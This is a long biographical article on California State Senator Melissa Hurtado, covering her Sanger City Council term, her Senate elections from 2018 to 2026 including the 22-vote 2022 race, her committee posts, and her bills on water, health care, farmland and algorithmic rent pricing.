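# Melissa Hurtado: Her Career from Sanger City Council to the California State Senate

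## Early life, education and the Sanger City Council

Melissa Hurtado is a Democrat who represents District 16 in the California State Senate. The district covers all of Kings County and parts of Kern, Tulare and Fresno counties, in the southern Central Valley, California's inland farming region. She joined the Senate in December 2018, after two years on the city council of Sanger, a town near Fresno. Her current term ends on December 7, 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Melissa Hurtado*, and she appears set to begin another. JoinCalifornia's *Melissa Hurtado*, an entry in an online archive of state elections, lists her as the District 16 winner on November 3, though it still shows her vote total as zero.

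### The Senate and its elections

The State Senate has 40 members, who each represent one district for four years. Half of the seats come up for election every two years, and Hurtado's was among the 20 on the ballot in 2026. The lower house, the Assembly, has 80 members with two-year terms. Democrats held a supermajority in both houses before the 2026 election, and Wolffe (2026), in *California’s legislative races put tech-backed Democrats and Republican gains to the test*, an election-day article for the news site CalMatters, did not expect them to lose it in either. A supermajority in the Senate is two-thirds of the members, or 27 senators. Democrats held 30 seats to the Republicans' 10, so three Democrats could have broken with their party on a bill and still left it with two-thirds.

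Candidates for the legislature first run in a top-two primary. They all appear on one ballot, whatever their party, and the top two advance to November, so two Democrats can face each other. Even a candidate who wins more than half of the primary vote must run again in November, a rule that Critical Report's *Sara Hernandez Outpaces Fellow Democrats in California Senate District 26* (2026) explained for that year's Senate races.

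California also limits legislators to 12 years of total service, which is three terms for a senator with no earlier legislative service. Boyle Heights Beat's *What to know about the race for State Senate District 26* (2026) gave 12 years as the longest that the winner of an open Los Angeles seat could stay. Hurtado has served eight years. A term starting in December 2026 would bring her to the limit in December 2030, and moving to the Assembly would not reset the count.

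### The southern Central Valley

Most descriptions of Hurtado's district begin with farming and oil. Her official biography, the California Senate Democrats' *Senator Melissa Hurtado*, mentions some of the world's most fertile farmland and one of the leading oil-producing counties in the United States. The district's growers depend on irrigation to produce fruit, vegetables and nuts.

Farms here need a great deal of water, but drought and worn-out canals make the supply unreliable. Some households also lack tap water that is safe to drink. In October 2026, Senator Melissa Hurtado's office (2026) announced 171 million dollars of continued support for a state program that helps communities get safe and affordable drinking water. Her office also describes a shortage of medical care, with residents driving long distances or waiting a long time to be seen. It worries that drought and climate change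 will interrupt food supplies.

KERO's *State Senate District 16 voters weigh competing visions for Central Valley*, a local television report on the 2026 primary, also lists water and the farm economy among the main issues, along with affordability, public safety and education. The emphasis on water and farming therefore doesn't come only from the senator's office, which has every reason to stress what her district lacks.

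### Sanger and Sacramento

Hurtado grew up in Sanger, 13 miles from Fresno. The town began as a sawmill and shipping point and became a city in 1911, according to the Fresno Council of Governments' page *City of Sanger*. The election database Ballot Book lists the population as 26,617 on its own *City of Sanger* page, so the phrase "tiny rural town" in Hurtado's official biography is somewhat exaggerated.

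Hurtado's parents were immigrants from Mexico who worked on farms. According to the *Legislator Profile* (2020) from Western Growers, a trade association of produce growers, they chose Sanger because they saw more opportunity in the Valley than elsewhere, and Hurtado calls what they were seeking the "Central Valley Dream."

Accounts of Hurtado's birthplace differ. Klein, in *In Election Upset, Sanger City Councilmember Hurtado On Way To State Senate*, a Valley Public Radio report from November 2018, gives it as Fresno, as does JoinCalifornia, which dates her birth to March 6, 1988. Appleton, in *How Sanger Democrat Melissa Hurtado came to be California’s youngest state legislator*, a Fresno Bee profile from the following month, gives it as Sanger, as does Western Growers. She attended Sanger High School. Sanger has since become somewhat less prominent in her public profile. She gave it as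 her hometown until 2022 and switched to Bakersfield, in Kern County, in 2023. Melissa Hurtado for State Senate's *Meet Senator Hurtado*, a campaign page that matches much of her official biography word for word, describes her as growing up "in the Valley."

Hurtado was the first in her family to graduate from college. She earned a degree in political science from Sacramento State, according to both CalMatters' *Melissa Hurtado* and The Climate Center's *Senator Melissa Hurtado*. Appleton writes that she studied "government and philosophy" there. The accounts may well be consistent, since many universities call political science "government." She also served as vice president of finance for the California College Democrats.

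After university she returned to the Valley and worked as a community organizer for public employees, focusing on wages, health coverage and pensions. Ballotpedia and Western Growers both mention this job but not the employer or the years. Klein names two of her employers: Planned Parenthood, the reproductive health organization, and Health Access California, a Sacramento consumer group that campaigns on health care.

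The sources differ on when Hurtado worked for Health Access. Klein writes that her nonprofit jobs came first, and that she then returned to Sanger and ran for the council in 2016. Appleton writes that she worked at Health Access for about a year, until she left to run for the Senate, which would put the job in the middle of her council term. Appleton's order is more likely. He quotes the group's executive director, Anthony Wright, and describes Hurtado explaining to Valley residents which health services they would lose under the Republican plan to roll back the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health insurance law. Congress fought over that plan in 2017, when she was already on the council. She also organized constituents and put their case to state legislators and members of Congress, which gave her some practice at lobbying the Legislature before she joined it.

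### The council race and two years in office

Hurtado won the nonpartisan race for the District 1 seat on the Sanger City Council on November 8, 2016, the day of the presidential election. She received 815 votes (68.2%) to Martin F. Castellano's 370, with ten write-in votes. Ballot Book's figure, which excludes write-ins, is 68.8%. The two mayoral candidates together received more than 6,400 votes, over five times the District 1 total. Daniel Martinez, who later spoke in support of her record, won the District 3 seat in the same election by 1,230 votes to 1,008.

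Sanger has a five-member council, which sets policy and adopts the budget, and a hired city manager, who runs the departments. A single council member can therefore fairly claim only part of the credit for what the city did.

There is little independent evidence about Hurtado's two years on the council. The most specific account comes from Martinez, whom Appleton interviewed after the Senate election. He said that during their time together the council improved police staffing and brought back the Sanger Youth Council, in which local students present their problems to the city's elected members. He also remembered Hurtado taking a real interest in residents' troubles. Martinez was a colleague and plainly an admirer, so his praise is weaker evidence than his account of the two measures, which other people in Sanger could have contradicted.

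Her campaign makes larger claims. According to Melissa Hurtado for State Senate, she and the city's leaders helped bring well-paid jobs to Sanger, balanced its budget and built a reserve, "all without raising taxes." Her official biography has the same list without the part about taxes. In 2020, Western Growers credited Hurtado with balancing a budget and building a reserve, without mentioning the city's leaders. The repetition adds no evidence, since none of the three versions includes an employer, a number of jobs or the size of the reserve, and their similar wording suggests that all of them come from Hurtado's own materials.

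On the day Hurtado won her seat, Sanger's voters also passed Measure S, which extended an existing three-quarter-cent sales tax for ten years. The tax was expected to raise $1.9 million a year, all of which had to go to public safety. Fresno County listed the measure as needing two-thirds of the vote, and it got 76.2%. ABC30's *Rising Cost of Police and Fire Protection* covered the original vote on the tax, which raised Sanger's sales tax to 8.725%, then the highest in the county.

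The campaign's claim is consistent with the ballot results, but modest. The tax increase predated her time on the council, voters renewed it before she took her seat, and the council could not have raised this kind of tax on its own because that required approval from two-thirds of voters. The ballot text for the renewal included a promise to keep police officers and add patrols, and Measure S probably funded some of the improvement in police staffing that Martinez described.

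### Why she ran for the Senate

In 2018, before her second year on the council was over, Hurtado ran for the State Senate in what was then District 14, and that November she beat the Republican incumbent, Andy Vidak. Appleton's profile, which draws on an interview of December 5, 2018, does not attribute her decision to any single event or grievance. She made broad promises to address the Valley's shortages of jobs, health care, clean water and good schools. Western Growers later presented the campaign as a way to carry her council advocacy to the state level. Her job at Health Access is a more concrete link to the campaign. She had spent about a year there telling people in the Valley what health care they could get and what they might lose, and she left to run.

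She also seems to have believed that the poorest towns in the district had no one speaking for them. She felt confident about reaching voters in places like Orange Cove, Arvin, Woodlake and Orosi, and Martinez thought this had won her the seat. He told Appleton that people there felt the state had neglected them, and he doubted that anyone in Orange Cove would even recognize Vidak.

Hurtado's plans were still vague a month after the election. She had no bills in preparation, but she meant to press for more state money for water, schools and jobs. She did support Temperance Flat, a proposed dam on the San Joaquin River that most of her party's leadership had rejected, and said she would raise the Valley's water problems with the incoming governor, Gavin Newsom. She might back a single-payer health system, in which one public insurer covers everybody, if the funding was clear, but she ruled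 out a new tax to fund it.

Fred Vanderhoof, the chairman of the Fresno County Republican Party, doubted that she would have much room to act on any of this. He told Appleton that in a state as Democratic as California, the leadership in Sacramento would expect a new senator to follow its policies. He recalled that Juan Arambula, a former assemblyman from the area, had gone against the Capitol establishment for his district and faced consequences for it. Hurtado said she was willing to do the same. She added that her time on the Sanger council had made her used to debate between colleagues who each believe they have good ideas.

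### The "youngest" claim

Klein also interviewed Hurtado in November 2018, a few days after the election, when her victory was likely but not yet certain. They discussed her background, her goals for the district and how she felt about being part of a wave of young women of color entering public office. Hurtado put less emphasis on her age than others did. She told Appleton that she did not plan to be a voice for her generation in particular, and said, "I don't think age or background matters."

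It has nevertheless become a standard part of how her supporters and the press describe her, through two claims that are easy to confuse but independent of each other. California Senate Democrats call her the youngest woman ever elected to the State Senate, which compares her with every woman who has won a seat there. Appleton's article calls her the youngest member of either house at the end of 2018, which compares her with the 119 other men and women who were about to serve alongside her.

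Hurtado was born in March 1988, so she was 30 on election day, November 6, 2018, as both Klein and Appleton report. Appleton's claim has better support, because Appleton was a reporter in Hurtado's region writing within weeks of the election, and anyone could have checked the claim against the list of sitting members. It would stop being true as soon as someone younger took a seat.

Hurtado may well be the youngest woman ever elected to the State Senate, but the sources mostly repeat the claim without supporting it. Her campaign and The Climate Center use the same words as her official biography, and none of the three compares her age with that of any earlier senator. CalMatters, a nonpartisan newsroom, makes no comparison either, but it words the claim more carefully, saying she "was" the youngest woman ever elected when she took office in 2018. The official biography uses the present tense,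 so its claim also covers every Senate election since then, including the one in November 2026. The safest description is that she won her Senate seat at 30 and, according to the Fresno Bee, was the youngest legislator in California when she took office.

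## Election results from 2018 to 2026

Hurtado has run for higher office four times, three times for the State Senate and once for Congress. In the table below, the figures up to 2024 are certified. The June 2026 figures are an unofficial count from the California Secretary of State's *State Senate District 16* (2026). The count is from June 9, a week after the primary, when the counties still had ballots to process.

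| Contest | Hurtado (D) | Leading opponent | Outcome for Hurtado |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 primary, old District 14 | 16,295 (23.2%) | Andy Vidak (R), 37,918 (54.1%) | Second, advanced |
| November 2018, old District 14 | 80,942 (55.8%) | Andy Vidak (R), 64,131 (44.2%) | Won by 16,811 |
| June 2022 primary, District 16 | 22,162 (29.5%) | David Shepard (R), 32,579 (43.4%) | Second, advanced |
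| November 2022, District 16 | 68,460 (50.01%) | David Shepard (R), 68,438 (49.99%) | Won by 22 |
| March 2024 primary, 22nd Congressional District | 8,733 (14.0%) | David Valadao (R), 20,479 (32.7%) | Fourth, eliminated |
| June 2026 primary, District 16 | 35,496 (35.7%) | Guillermo Gonzalez (R), 44,728 (45.0%) | Second, advanced |
| November 2026, District 16 | Not yet certified | Guillermo Gonzalez (R) | Listed as winner |

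### The 2018 upset

In the June 2018 primary, Vidak won more votes than his three Democratic opponents combined and finished 31 points ahead of Hurtado. That gap made her position look worse than it was, because the Democrats' combined 45.9% was split between her, Abigail Solis, who won 14.9%, and Ruben Macareno, who won 7.8%.

The number of votes then more than doubled, from 70,090 in June to 145,073 in November. Vidak added about 26,000 to his June total. Hurtado finished almost 49,000 votes above the combined June total of all three Democrats, so about 65% of the net increase went to her. Klein counted her victory among the few surprises in that year's legislative elections. Democrats gained three State Senate seats overall.

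### New boundaries and a new district

Hurtado never had to defend the seat she won in 2018, because its boundaries changed before her term ended. California leaves redistricting to a citizens' commission of five Democrats, five Republicans and four people who belong to neither party. A map needs nine of the 14 votes, including three from each group, according to Ballotpedia's *California State Senate District 16*. The commission approved the new legislative maps unanimously on December 20, 2021. Even-numbered Senate districts, including Hurtado's, switched to the new lines at the 2022 election, and odd-numbered ones in 2024.

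Hurtado seems to have wanted at first to stay in Sanger, her hometown. On December 30, 2021, the Fresno news site GV Wire ran an article on why she was risking her political career to remain there. Sanger probably fell in the new District 14, though the evidence is indirect. According to JoinCalifornia, Hurtado's sister Esmeralda, who has served on the Sanger council since 2020, opened a campaign account for a 2026 race in District 14 and closed it in December 2022. If Hurtado had run there, she would probably have faced Anna Caballero, another Democratic senator, who went on to win the seat. Hurtado chose District 16 instead, which probably explains why her listed hometown later changed to Bakersfield.

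District 16 was previously a very different seat, which Republican Shannon Grove won with 64.2% of the vote in 2018. Registration figures from February 2020 that show the district as 41.4% Republican and 29.0% Democratic describe Grove's old seat, not the electorate Hurtado faced. Election listings disagree about whether 2022 was a Democratic gain or a Democratic hold. Both labels are defensible because a Republican had represented the old District 16, but Hurtado was already a Democratic senator.

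The June 2022 primary is a better guide to the new district. Shepard and a second Republican, Gregory Tatum, took 51.4% of the vote. Hurtado and two other Democrats, Nicole Parra and Bryan Osorio, took the other 48.6%. Both parties had reason to think they could win, which helps explain why the five candidates raised just over $7 million. That was nearly half of the total Ballotpedia records for District 16 races from 2000 to 2022, including those held under earlier boundaries.

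### The 2022 count

Shepard had 52.6% of the vote the day after the November election and 53.4% the next day. His lead began to shrink on November 11. By November 21 he was down to 50.18%, and on December 2, the Friday before the new Legislature met, Hurtado moved ahead by 12 votes.

The Senate opened its session on December 5 without seating either candidate, which JoinCalifornia describes as unprecedented. Kern County finished counting on December 8, a month after the election. KVPR's *Kern County elections office says it finished counting votes, Hurtado still leads* (2022) gave her lead that day as 24 votes, then changed it to 20 when the Secretary of State updated the total in the afternoon. Neither campaign claimed victory. Senate Republican leaders wanted to block her, according to a December 9 GV Wire report that JoinCalifornia cites, but Hurtado took the oath the next day.

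Ballotpedia instead dates the start of her term to December 5, the first Monday in December, when California legislators normally take office. It seems to have followed that rule. JoinCalifornia's account is specific to this race and explains the delay, so December 10 is the better date for her swearing-in. District 16 had no sitting senator for the five days in between.

Shepard announced on December 14 that he had asked county officials for a recount. Before it began, ten more ballots turned up in the Kern County elections office. A judge agreed on December 19 to extend the count, and Hurtado's lead grew from 20 votes to 22. The certified result was 68,460 to 68,438.

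The recount then slightly narrowed Hurtado's lead, which was 16 votes on December 27, 17 on January 4, and 15 on January 5, when Kings County reported its final numbers. Shepard conceded on January 18, 2023. Because the recount had not changed the winner, the Secretary of State did not certify the revised numbers, and the official margin is still 22 votes.

Sources disagree about Hurtado's margin mostly because they use counts from different dates. The 20-vote figure is the state's running total from December 8, before the ten extra ballots. Some accounts give 13, which matches none of the dated totals on JoinCalifornia. It may be a late recount tally, since the lead had already dropped to 15 almost two weeks before Shepard conceded. A margin of 22 is about one vote in every 6,200, and JoinCalifornia ranks the contest as the closest in State Senate history by percentage.

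### The run for Congress in 2024

Six months after Shepard conceded, Hurtado filed to run for the U.S. House of Representatives in the 22nd District, which the Republican David Valadao held. She could run without giving up her state Senate seat because her term ran until December 2026.

Her candidacy risked leaving the November ballot without a Democrat. Only two candidates could advance from the primary, which had two Democrats, Hurtado and Rudy Salas, and two Republicans, Valadao and Chris Mathys. If each party's voters split evenly between its two candidates and more people voted Republican, both Republicans could advance.

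In the primary of March 5, 2024, Valadao came first with 32.7% of the vote, Salas second with 31.3%, Mathys third with 22.0%, and Hurtado fourth with 14.0%. She had suspended her campaign by March 7.

Hurtado and Salas received 28,325 votes between them, more than twice Mathys's 13,745, so at least one of them would have finished ahead of him no matter how they divided those votes. Democrats would have been at risk if both parties' votes had split more evenly. Valadao and Mathys received 34,224 votes together, so an even split in each party would have given each Republican about 17,100 votes and each Democrat about 14,200. Either Valadao's large lead over Mathys or Salas's large lead over Hurtado was enough to keep Democrats safe.

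### The 2026 campaign

Hurtado's Republican opponent in 2026, Gonzalez, had worked in Congressman Valadao's district office since 2022, according to JoinCalifornia's *Guillermo Gonzalez*. She also had a Democratic challenger, Manpreet Kaur, the vice mayor of Bakersfield. KERO called the contest one of the most closely watched in the Central Valley. Hurtado campaigned on her record in Sacramento, including her support for agriculture and the resources she had brought to the district.

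With only one Republican in a field of three, at least one Democrat was certain to advance. Hurtado's immediate problem in June was therefore Kaur, and she finished 16,377 votes ahead of her in the June 9 count. The county figures were very uneven:

| County | Hurtado | Kaur | Gonzalez | Votes counted by June 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kern | 37.5% | 27.0% | 35.5% | 48,161 |
| Tulare | 37.0% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 26,661 |
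| Kings | 32.0% | 11.5% | 56.6% | 21,325 |
| Fresno | 24.5% | 8.9% | 66.5% | 3,196 |

Kern County cast almost half the vote and was the only county where Hurtado beat Gonzalez. The two Democrats together had 64.5% there, according to the California Secretary of State's count. In Tulare County, their combined total was 183 votes short of Gonzalez's. He had a clear majority in Kings County and an even larger one in the small part of Fresno County that belongs to the district. Hurtado began her career in Fresno County, on the Sanger City Council, but the county now supplies only about 3% of the votes in her primary.

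Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor, endorsed Hurtado in Kern County in September, on his first visit there since the primary (Hoyle, 2026, *Xavier Becerra endorses state Sen. Melissa Hurtado for reelection*). Two months later, a majority of the county's voters backed Becerra, which no Democratic candidate for governor had achieved in more than 45 years, according to Alvarez (2026, *Kern County goes blue in the midterms, backs Democrat Xavier Becerra*).

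Other Democrats did well in the area too. Hoyle (2026) described several local and statewide contests moving toward Democratic candidates as of November 12 in *Many statewide races likely to turn Kern County 'Blue' for first time*. The day after the election, Alvarado (2026) reported in *Randy Villegas projected to win 22nd Congressional District race* that Villegas had unofficially unseated Valadao. Democrats also appear to have gained two state Senate seats, which would give them 32 of the 40.

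JoinCalifornia still has no vote totals for Hurtado's win, and the Secretary of State has until December 11 to certify the result. The new term begins on Monday, December 7, so Hurtado may take her oath before her margin is official.

### June votes and November votes

Hurtado's second-place finishes in all three of her Senate primaries understate her strength, and the combined Democratic vote is a better baseline. In 2018, Democrats won 45.9% in the June primary and Hurtado won 55.8% in November, a gain of almost ten points. In 2022, Democrats won 48.6% in the primary, and she gained only about a point and a half in November. In the June 2026 primary, the two Democrats won a combined 55.0%, so for the first time she entered the November campaign with her party above half.

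Turnout probably explains much of the difference between June and November. The number of votes rose by 107% from June to November in 2018 and by 82% in 2022, and both times the larger electorate was more Democratic. A similar rise is possible in 2026, since the votes counted by June 9 equaled only about a quarter of the district's 402,780 registered voters. However, the totals don't distinguish people who skipped the primary from people who voted in both rounds and changed their minds.

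Results from two other inland districts suggest roughly how much Hurtado's share may have risen in November 2026. The Democratic share rose from 41.3% in June to 48.2% in November in District 4, and from 43.8% to 49.4% in District 6. A similar rise would put Hurtado a little above 60%. This is only a guess until the certified count appears, because her own earlier gains ranged from 1.5 to 10 points.

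The order in which counties process ballots can make an early lead misleading, though it does not affect who wins. In 2022, Shepard's share fell by more than three points after the first Thursday. Vidak's share also fell during the count in a 2013 special election for a seat also called District 16. A local station reported on May 22 that he had won outright, but two days later another reported that he had fallen below 50%. He finished with 49.8% and had to win a runoff in July.

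Late ballots do not always help Democrats, however. Gonzalez's lead over Hurtado grew from 9,232 votes in the state's June 9 count to 9,626 in ABC30's *Election Results* (2026), updated almost a day later. The batch of ballots added between the two counts was small, and some of the late Democratic votes may have gone to Kaur.

These results are weak evidence of Hurtado's personal popularity. People who vote for her in November may do so because she is a Democrat, and her one comfortable certified win came in a year when her party was gaining seats. Her share of the Democratic vote in each primary is more informative, because a good year for the party does not favor one Democrat over another. She won 51% of the Democratic vote in 2018, 61% in 2022 and 65% in 2026. In the congressional primary, she won only 31%, less than half of Salas's share.

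Even these figures depend on who else was running and whether Hurtado was a sitting senator, as she was in the last three primaries but not the first. A well-known local rival could take many votes from her. In 2026 she took about 74% of the Democratic vote in Kings, Tulare and Fresno counties, but only 58% in Kern, where Kaur held office.

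## Committee posts and legislation

Hurtado has chaired Senate committees on social services and farming and, since December 2025, a panel that handles part of the state budget. The Senate's leader, the president pro tempore, chooses committee members, and the Rules Committee ratifies the choices. Her posts since 2021 include:

| Dates | Chair | Other seats |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2021 and early 2024 | Human Services; Select Committee on Human Security | Agriculture (vice chair) |
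| 2024, from February | Agriculture | Environmental Quality; Health; Human Services; Natural Resources and Water; joint committee on climate policy |
| 2025 | Agriculture | Banking; Energy and Utilities; Environmental Quality; Governmental Organization; Natural Resources and Water; joint committee on climate policy |
| From December 2025 | Budget Subcommittee No. 4; Agriculture until February 2026 | Budget and Fiscal Review; Joint Legislative Budget Committee (from February 2026); Banking; Energy and Utilities; Environmental Quality; Governmental Organization; joint committee on climate policy |

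The first row comes from Hurtado's California Senate Democrats biography, which mentions a 2021 appointment and so dates from that year or later. It still lists her as chairwoman of Human Services, although the press releases below it run to November 2026. By February 2024, Marie Alvarado-Gil chaired that committee and Hurtado was an ordinary member, according to the Office of Senator Mike McGuire (2024), the Senate leader at the time. Hurtado was chairing Agriculture by then, so she led the two committees one after the other. The 2025 row comes from *Senate Leader McGuire Announces Leadership Team, Committee Membership for 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2024). The release's date of January 3, 2024, must be a misprint for 2025, because it includes senators who won their seats in November 2024.

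In *Senate Leader Limón Announces Leadership and Committee Membership Appointments*, McGuire's successor, Monique Limón, removed Hurtado from the Agriculture Committee and the Natural Resources and Water Committee, the two closest to her district's main concerns, and gave her the budget posts instead. The changes to the budget and water committees took effect immediately, and the others on February 1, 2026. KEYT's *State Senate Leader Monique Limón announces next session's committee assignments* (2025) covered the announcement on December 24.

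Budget Subcommittee No. 4 examines spending on state administration. Its subjects include housing and homelessness, consumer protection, insurance, technology, economic development and veterans, according to *Senator Cabaldon Named Chair of Key Budget Subcommittee*, from the Office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon. Cabaldon chaired the subcommittee before Hurtado and is still one of its four members. As chair, Hurtado has led a hearing on how state departments run homelessness programs and spend the money, according to her office.

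The Joint Legislative Budget Committee has eight members from each house, according to CalMatters' *Joint Legislative Budget Committee*. It oversees the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, and reviews some spending changes the governor's administration proposes after the budget passes. Hurtado probably has more direct influence as subcommittee chair, because she runs the hearings on one part of the budget.

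### Water and drought

Hurtado's most ambitious early water bill, SB 559 (2019), concerned federal funding for the Friant-Kern Canal, which carries San Joaquin River water down the east side of the Valley. Growers' groundwater pumping had made parts of the canal sink, so it could no longer carry its full flow. The bill passed both houses but did not become law. The California Target Book, a database of state politics, lists it as "enrolled," the stage at which a bill goes to the governor. The governor almost certainly vetoed it, since a California bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it in time.

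Hurtado had a smaller role in SB 200 (2019), the state's main drinking water law, as a coauthor rather than its author. The law created the fund behind the SAFER program (Safe and Affordable Funding for Equity and Resilience). According to the Office of Senator Melissa Hurtado (2026), the $171 million she announced on October 8, 2026, at a groundwater recharge basin in Tulare County keeps the program going. The announcement is better evidence that she supports SAFER than that she secured the money.

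The water bills that she wrote and got into law are narrower:

- SB 513 (2019) dealt with state grants for interim relief to people who depend on private wells.
- SB 974 (2020) gave certain small water systems in disadvantaged communities an exemption from the state's environmental review law.
- SB 1156 (2024) dealt with conflicts of interest and financial disclosure at groundwater agencies, the local bodies that manage pumping.

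Her larger proposals did worse. SB 1066 (2022), a pilot program of drought aid for farmworkers, passed both houses but did not become law, and a version that also covered floods failed in the next session. A bill on how the state forecasts its water supply failed in 2023–24 but passed both houses in 2025–26 as SB 224. The California Target Book did not list SB 224 as law in July 2026.

### Health care

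SB 1110 (2020) was meant to train more doctors from underrepresented groups, at a time when the pandemic had exposed a shortage of minority health care providers. It would have created the California Medicine Scholars Program, which Hurtado's office described as a three-year pilot in four regions that gave community college students a path toward medical school. The bill failed, and Hurtado reintroduced it the following session as SB 40, which also failed. She might still have pursued the idea through the budget, a common way to start a pilot program.

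She had more success with health coverage. SB 260 (2019), on automatic enrollment in health insurance, became law in her first session and fits closely with her earlier work at Health Access. SB 428 (2021), on insurance coverage of screening for childhood trauma, and SB 1183 (2024), on nursing programs at community colleges, also became law.

### Farmland and food

In 2022 Hurtado tried to bar foreign governments from buying, leasing or holding a controlling interest in California farmland, out of concern that they could gain control over part of the food supply. Her bill, SB 1084, passed both houses but did not become law, which again suggests a veto. She tried again in 2023 with SB 224, but that bill failed, as did SB 1153 (2024), which dealt with hedge funds that own farmland. Her later water forecasting bill is also numbered SB 224 because numbering restarts every session.

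Hurtado's bill for a statewide policy on access to healthy food failed in 2021–22 but became law in the next session as SB 628. She also wrote SB 892 (2022), a law on cybersecurity in farming, food and water systems.

### Algorithmic pricing

Hurtado's longest fight has been over pricing software. A small example with invented numbers shows how such software could raise prices without an explicit agreement. Suppose two landlords in the same town each rent out 100 apartments at $2,000 a month and have 15 more standing empty. The table gives each landlord's monthly income:

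| Rents | Landlord A | Landlord B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2,000 | 100 tenants, $200,000 | 100 tenants, $200,000 |
| A charges $2,200, B charges $2,000 | 85 tenants, $187,000 | 112 tenants, $224,000 |
| Both charge $2,200 | 96 tenants, $211,200 | 96 tenants, $211,200 |

Both landlords would earn more if they raised rents together. But whatever one of them charges, the other earns more by staying at $2,000, so competition holds rents down.

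If both landlords feed their private lease and vacancy data into the same pricing program, it can calculate that a rent of $2,200 is better for the pair and recommend it to each of them. If they usually follow its recommendations, rents rise by 10% even though the landlords have never spoken to each other. The program can also detect a rent cut quickly and recommend that the other landlord match it, which removes most of the reward for undercutting.

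This is difficult to address under antitrust law. California's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, requires joint action through an open or tacit agreement, and exchanging price information is not illegal by itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 295 (Hurtado)* (2025) describes lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents using private data from competing landlords. Courts had dismissed similar claims against hotels that used another company's software, partly because the hotels were free to ignore the recommended prices. The committee also cites a 2024 White House estimate that anticompetitive pricing cost renters in buildings using such software an average of $70 a month.

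Hurtado's first bill on the subject, SB 1154 (2024), died in the Senate Judiciary Committee. She introduced SB 295 in February 2025. It would have made a company liable for supplying a pricing algorithm to competitors if the company expected them to set prices with it and knew, or should have known, that the algorithm processed their confidential data. A business that used the algorithm's recommendations would also have been liable if it knew, or should have known, that the algorithm used such data and that a competitor relied on it too. Prosecutors would not have had to prove an agreement. In the example, they could have sued both landlords and the software company.

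The AIDS Healthcare Foundation sponsored SB 295 and argued that rent-setting software was worsening homelessness in California. The City of Emeryville and the Private Equity Stakeholder Project also supported the bill. More than 20 organizations opposed it, including associations of grocers, hospitals, hotels, insurers and landlords. RealPage opposed it unless amended. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that ordinary businesses use pricing algorithms to respond to supply and demand, and that price fixing was already illegal with or without a computer. The ordinary use of these algorithms is a fair reason to avoid a broad ban, but existing law does not settle the matter because the bill targeted cases in which nobody could prove an agreement.

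Hurtado made many concessions to keep the bill moving. The first version in CalMatters' *SB 295* (2025) banned any pricing algorithm that used competitor data and required reports on algorithms to the Attorney General and notices to customers. Later versions dropped the reports and notices, cut the maximum civil penalty from $1 million to $25,000 per violation, and exempted data more than a year old. They also exempted insurers and protected businesses that had made reasonable checks. Bloomberg Government's *Curbs on Algorithmic Pricing Advanced by California Lawmakers* (2025) reported in August that amendments had added an exemption for credit reporting tools. One change broadened the bill. An intermediate version covered only people with "actual knowledge" of the competitor data, but the final version also covered those who should have known.

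The Senate passed SB 295 by 29 votes to 10 in June, but despite the concessions, the Assembly refused to pass it on September 13, with 13 votes in favor and 24 against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB295* (2025). The other 43 members did not vote. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting against, and members can let a bill fail without openly opposing it.

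A competing bill by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, AB 325, became law that October. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting a recommended price. Under AB 325, a prosecutor in the landlord example would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. This is the main difference from SB 295, and probably much of the reason business groups fought Hurtado's bill so hard.

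SB 295 was still eligible for another vote in 2026 because an Assembly member had moved to reconsider the earlier one. In a July 30 letter, *SB 295 (Hurtado)* (2026), the California Apartment Association and other property groups asked Hurtado to drop the bill and give AB 325 time to work. They correctly warned that penalties would add up fast. Each month of use counted as a separate violation, so a single landlord could have owed up to $300,000 for a year. But the letter goes too far in suggesting that a business could be liable without accepting the software's recommendation. The bill applied to a customer only if the customer used the recommendation to set a price.

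Hurtado decided not to move SB 295 forward, the California Apartment Association reported in August. Lobbying reports that mention the bill total $4.3 million, according to the California Target Book. One report often covers many bills, so spending on SB 295 alone was probably much smaller.

### Antitrust penalties

On the day the Assembly rejected SB 295, the Legislature passed another of Hurtado's antitrust bills, SB 763, which raised the penalties for violating the Cartwright Act. The maximum criminal fine for a company had been $1 million since 1975, and supporters argued that large companies could treat it as a cost of doing business. An earlier version, SB 697, had failed in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in 2024.

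Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsored SB 763, which initially set the maximum fine for companies at $100 million to match federal law. Three advocacy groups supported it, and 15 business and trade organizations opposed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 763 (Hurtado)* (2025). The opponents pointed out that the Cartwright Act covers more conduct than federal antitrust law, so equal fines would punish some conduct that federal law allows.

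The final maximum fine was $6 million, far below the original proposal and about what $1 million in 1975 is worth today. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Vote to Increase Fines Under Antitrust Law* (2025) lists the new maximum for individuals as $1 million, up from $250,000. Courts can now also impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The change matters less than it seems in the biggest cases, because courts could already fine a violator twice the gain or loss from the violation if that exceeded the fixed maximum.

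Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 6, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Approves Higher Penalties Under California Antitrust Law* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *California modernizes antitrust law* (2025), a law firm's summary, dates the signing to October 8, but Bloomberg Law had published its report by then. AB 325, the algorithm ban that passed instead of Hurtado's, is part of the Cartwright Act, so her higher penalties should apply to it.

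### Airports and the Valley Taxpayers Protection Plan

SB 661 had the widest support of Hurtado's major recent bills, but it failed. It would have put part of the state's jet fuel sales tax revenue into an account for airports, to pay for infrastructure and attract new flights. Hurtado promoted it at Meadows Field, Bakersfield's airport, alongside the city's mayor, a Kern County supervisor and labor leaders, according to her office's *Sen. Hurtado, Kern County Officials and Local Labor Announce Bill Seeking Funding*.

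The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB661* (2025). The Assembly also passed it unanimously in August 2026, her office reported in *Hurtado's Aviation Infrastructure Bill Clears Assembly and Returns to Senate* (2026). Hurtado reported Newsom's veto on September 30. The bill would have taken money from other uses of the tax, which may have been a reason for the veto. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house but has not done so for decades.

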